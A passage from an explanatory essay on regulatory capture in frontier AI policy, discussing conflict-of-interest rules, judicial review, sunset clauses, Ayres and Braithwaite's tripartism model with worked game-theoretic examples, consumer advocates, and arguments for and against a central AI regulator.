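A narrower ban could cover only companies whose cases the official had recently handled. In most industries, that would leave plenty of other employers. But an official who supervises frontier developers may have dealt with all of them within a year, so even a narrow ban could bar the official from most of the industry.

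### Committees, courts and expiry dates

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires American advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but doesn't define balance. President Trump could therefore fill his science council mostly with technology executives and investors. Rules meant to ensure independence can also unbalance a committee. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but still allowed scientists employed by industry to serve. A federal court overturned the policy in 2020.

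Balanced consultation probably matters most before anyone drafts a law. A European expert told Wei and colleagues that this stage may be the most important because it determines what the draft looks like. Wei and colleagues recommend involving groups from outside the industry at this point, but warn that wide consultation can slow policymaking.

Judges and a White House office already review many federal rules, so companies have less reason to capture only the agency that writes them. Review works better against entry-barrier capture than against corrosive capture, because an agency that does nothing produces no rule to review. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has also presumed that courts should not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

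Fear of capture can make judicial review harmful. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how American campaign groups sued to narrow agencies' discretion, and judges who had read about capture agreed. Agencies struggled to settle difficult questions, and influence within them moved from the people who made policies work to the people who defended those policies in court. These effects would be worse in AI regulation, where a detailed rule may be out of date by the time a court approves it.

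A sunset clause makes a law or agency expire unless legislators renew it. Colorado began using these clauses widely in 1976, and more than 30 states followed within a few years, though several later abandoned them. Expiry would help remove an AI licensing system that had become a barrier to start-ups. But it would also help companies that wanted no rules, because 41 US senators could usually block the renewal. A compulsory review without automatic expiry, as in the EU's AI Act, carries less of this risk, though legislators can ignore its findings.

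### A third player

Most of these safeguards keep officials and companies at a distance, which makes it harder for them to cooperate. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) looked for a way to let them cooperate without this leading to collusion. They started from a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised, in which a regulator wants a factory to emit less sulphur.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
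|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In a single year, whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict. If both follow these incentives, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, although cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

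Cooperation becomes possible if they play every year and the regulator punishes evasion with strictness. A firm that evades then saves $1 million this year but pays $3 million instead of $2 million in each later year. If it values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, the later losses are worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

million dollars. They outweigh the saving when δ is more than one half. δ is lower if the two sides may not meet again, so cooperation depends on a lasting relationship.

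Capture, like cooperation, depends on a lasting relationship between regulator and firm. A 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, which Ayres and Braithwaite cite, found that agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few companies, covered one industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. Either capture or cooperation could explain that pattern. Rotating inspectors makes corruption harder, but it also prevents the trust that cooperation needs. Frontier AI regulation has the same problem because there are only a handful of developers and few experts who have never worked for one.

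Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured official as one who cares partly about the firm's costs. Suppose a ton of sulphur does $40,000 of harm, so 25 tons are worth $1 million. Becoming strict with a firm that evades gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. An official who gives weight α to the firm and 1 − α to the public will let the evasion pass if

2α > 1 − α

which means that α is more than one third. The firm can then evade every year for $1 million.

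The same sympathy can be useful because it also stops the official from making excessive demands of a firm that has cooperated, since those demands again gain the public $1 million and cost the firm $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite call it "efficient capture" when such sympathy turns mutual hostility into cooperation. By the usual definition it isn't capture, because the public gains too.

Their remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group that sees everything the regulator sees, has a seat when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and can take the firm to court under the same law. The group could be a trade union in a dispute about workplace safety, or even an association of car rental firms in one about car quality. If the regulator ignores a firm's evasion of the rules, the group can act instead.

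Capture costs more when a firm must win over several groups as well as the official. In the example, the firm gains $1 million a year by evading the rules under a lenient official. If winning over the official costs $300,000 a year, capture is profitable. If the firm must also win over three groups at $300,000 each, the total rises to $1.2 million, and complying is the better choice. If any one group refuses every approach, the money spent on the others is wasted.

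### Who watches the group?

The firm may capture the watchdog group as well. Because it could also capture a second group added to watch the first, Ayres and Braithwaite want groups to compete for the role. Members must be able to see what their leaders agreed to, and to vote them out or leave to form a rival group. The threat of a rival can be enough, just as a possible new competitor may hold down prices in a market.

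A consumer federation in Australia used such a threat in the early 1980s. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that it had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes so it could join later. The standards association had reason to warn the federation about anything important, because the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble.

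A group could also be too aggressive. If it can't tell whether a firm is cheating, it gains by always demanding strictness, because that removes 25 more tons whether or not the firm is cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite think better information would make such groups more reasonable. Scholz studied workplace safety in 34 American states and found that enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor.

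Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underrate the subtle influence of interest groups and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

AI adds two difficulties. Competition between rival groups offers less protection when they depend on the same donor, as several AI safety groups do. Sharing everything the regulator knows could reveal how to steal or misuse a model, so a group's representatives would need security clearance and couldn't tell their members much of what they learned.

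### Public advocates

Most American states have a consumer advocate's office, which is close to a publicly funded third player. When a state commission sets electricity prices, the office can examine the company's accounts, call experts and appeal. Customers usually pay for the office through their bills, which avoids Olson's free-rider problem by collecting the few cents per household that nobody would contribute alone.

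The evidence on consumer advocates is fairly encouraging. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied American electricity regulation and found that commissions tended to allow companies lower returns in states with an advocate. States that create advocates may be tougher on companies anyway, so the advocates may not account for all of the difference. In Florida, the advocate often settled directly with utilities. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that these settlements gave customers large price cuts in return for giving companies more freedom in how they earned and reported profits.

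A 1988 ballot measure in California lets anyone challenge an insurer's proposed rates and recover their costs if they contribute substantially to the decision. Opening the process to everyone evidently does not guarantee much competition, since one group, Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure, has brought most of the challenges and received most of the fees. The group says it has saved customers billions of dollars, while insurers blame the system for delays and for rates too low to cover wildfires.

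An AI advocate's job would be less obvious. Nearly all electricity customers want lower bills, but the public disagrees about how much to slow progress for the sake of safety. The office might do best with a narrow task, such as challenging a regulator that accepts an incomplete safety report.

### Closer contact or stricter separation?

The two main studies of capture in AI policy recommend several of the same remedies, including more transparency, independent research and a larger role for civil society. They differ in emphasis and on how closely governments should work with companies.

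| | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact with industry** | Necessary for expertise, but other groups need more access | Binding rules, with public and private interests kept separate |
| **Main source of change** | Technical staff and independent funding | Public campaigns, lawsuits, journalism and labour organising |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Stricter ethics rules, weighed against recruitment | Declarations in rule-making and at academic conferences |
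| **Evidence** | 17 interviews and earlier research | 100 news articles and lessons from other industries |

Birhane and colleagues take the idea of separation partly from tobacco control. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty tell governments to deal with the industry only when strictly necessary. That suits a health ministry, which needs little from cigarette makers and wants people to smoke less. But an AI regulator needs to know how developers train and test their models, and usually wants people to benefit from those models.

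But Wei and colleagues' recommendations work only if governments choose to become more independent. Birhane and colleagues point out that safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is well advanced, because the officials who would have to adopt them may not want to. Birhane and colleagues therefore look to outside pressure, citing a campaign that helped persuade the US government in 2021 to support waiving patents on Covid vaccines. They also cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism shifts public opinion but only moderate evidence that it influences voting. Neither the vaccine campaign nor the review shows that campaigns produce better rules.

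Reiss (2012) treats the question of when a close relationship between industry and regulator serves the public as an empirical one. The answer may depend on the task. A law can require companies to report test results and answer officials' questions in writing, which provides information without social ties. Officials could then keep companies out of the drafting until everyone can comment. Written answers will miss some of what an engineer could explain in person, so an agency with few experts may need closer contact at first. Vivek Chilukuri, the think-tank researcher quoted by Chalfant, expects narrowing the gap in expertise to take time. Rules on contact could become stricter as the agency hires its own experts.

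### The argument against a central regulator

Wansley (2015) describes scholars who disagree about interest-group influence. Some come close to calling all legislation wasteful and giving up on regulation in the public interest, while others think the influence is greatly exaggerated.

Dickinson is closer to the pessimists and wants few new AI laws, partly because of the risk of capture. He considers AI especially vulnerable to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Ball also opposes a central AI regulator, for practical and political reasons.

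Courts do have some advantages. A judge hears cases about many industries and may never see the same company again, so the lasting relationships that capture depends on are less likely to form. Lawyers who take a share of the damages have a reason to represent people who couldn't otherwise afford to sue. Antitrust law can also limit a dominant company's power directly, without creating a new rule for the company to shape.

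This argument is weak because it often compares a captured regulator with an ideal alternative. Suppose a new agency would be worth 100 to the public if it stayed independent, 60 under weak capture and minus 100 under strong capture. If the chances are 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the agency is worth 40 on average. That is better than having no rule, which is worth 0, but worse than a liability system worth 50, so the risk of capture alone doesn't determine whether to create the agency.

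Industries also lobby over liability. In 1957 Congress capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. In 2005 it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Ball's scheme offers certified AI developers similar protection. He does not dismiss liability law, but thinks it has shortcomings for governing the transition to advanced AI.

One shortcoming of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance might help, though it would need a new law and someone to enforce it.

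Existing laws also depend on capable officials. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken some rules for up to ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening. The example was Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements, which old anti-discrimination laws already covered. Antitrust agencies can be captured too.

Warnings about capture can themselves serve an industry. A forum post called *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for the practice of companies complaining of capture to prevent regulation. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where the idea that the taxi industry had captured its regulator helped justify deregulating rides for hire. The complaint may well have been fair, but it also suited the new ride-hailing companies.

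A regulator's design affects how much companies gain by capturing it. An agency that can only demand information can do a company few favours, while one that issues licences can keep out its rivals. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest regulating only the dominant firms in some industries, so that competition from the others limits the harm a captured regulator can do. SB 53's revenue threshold has a similar effect. But competition won't protect the public if the regulator ignores a dangerous model.

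People who oppose a central AI regulator because of capture should therefore show that the proposed agency, given its powers, is likely to be strongly captured. They also need to show that liability, antitrust or existing law would protect the public better, even after companies had lobbied over those too. Supporters of a regulator need to identify harm that courts and existing agencies would fail to prevent. They should also show that their bill would still leave the public better off if the industry won many of the amendments it wants.
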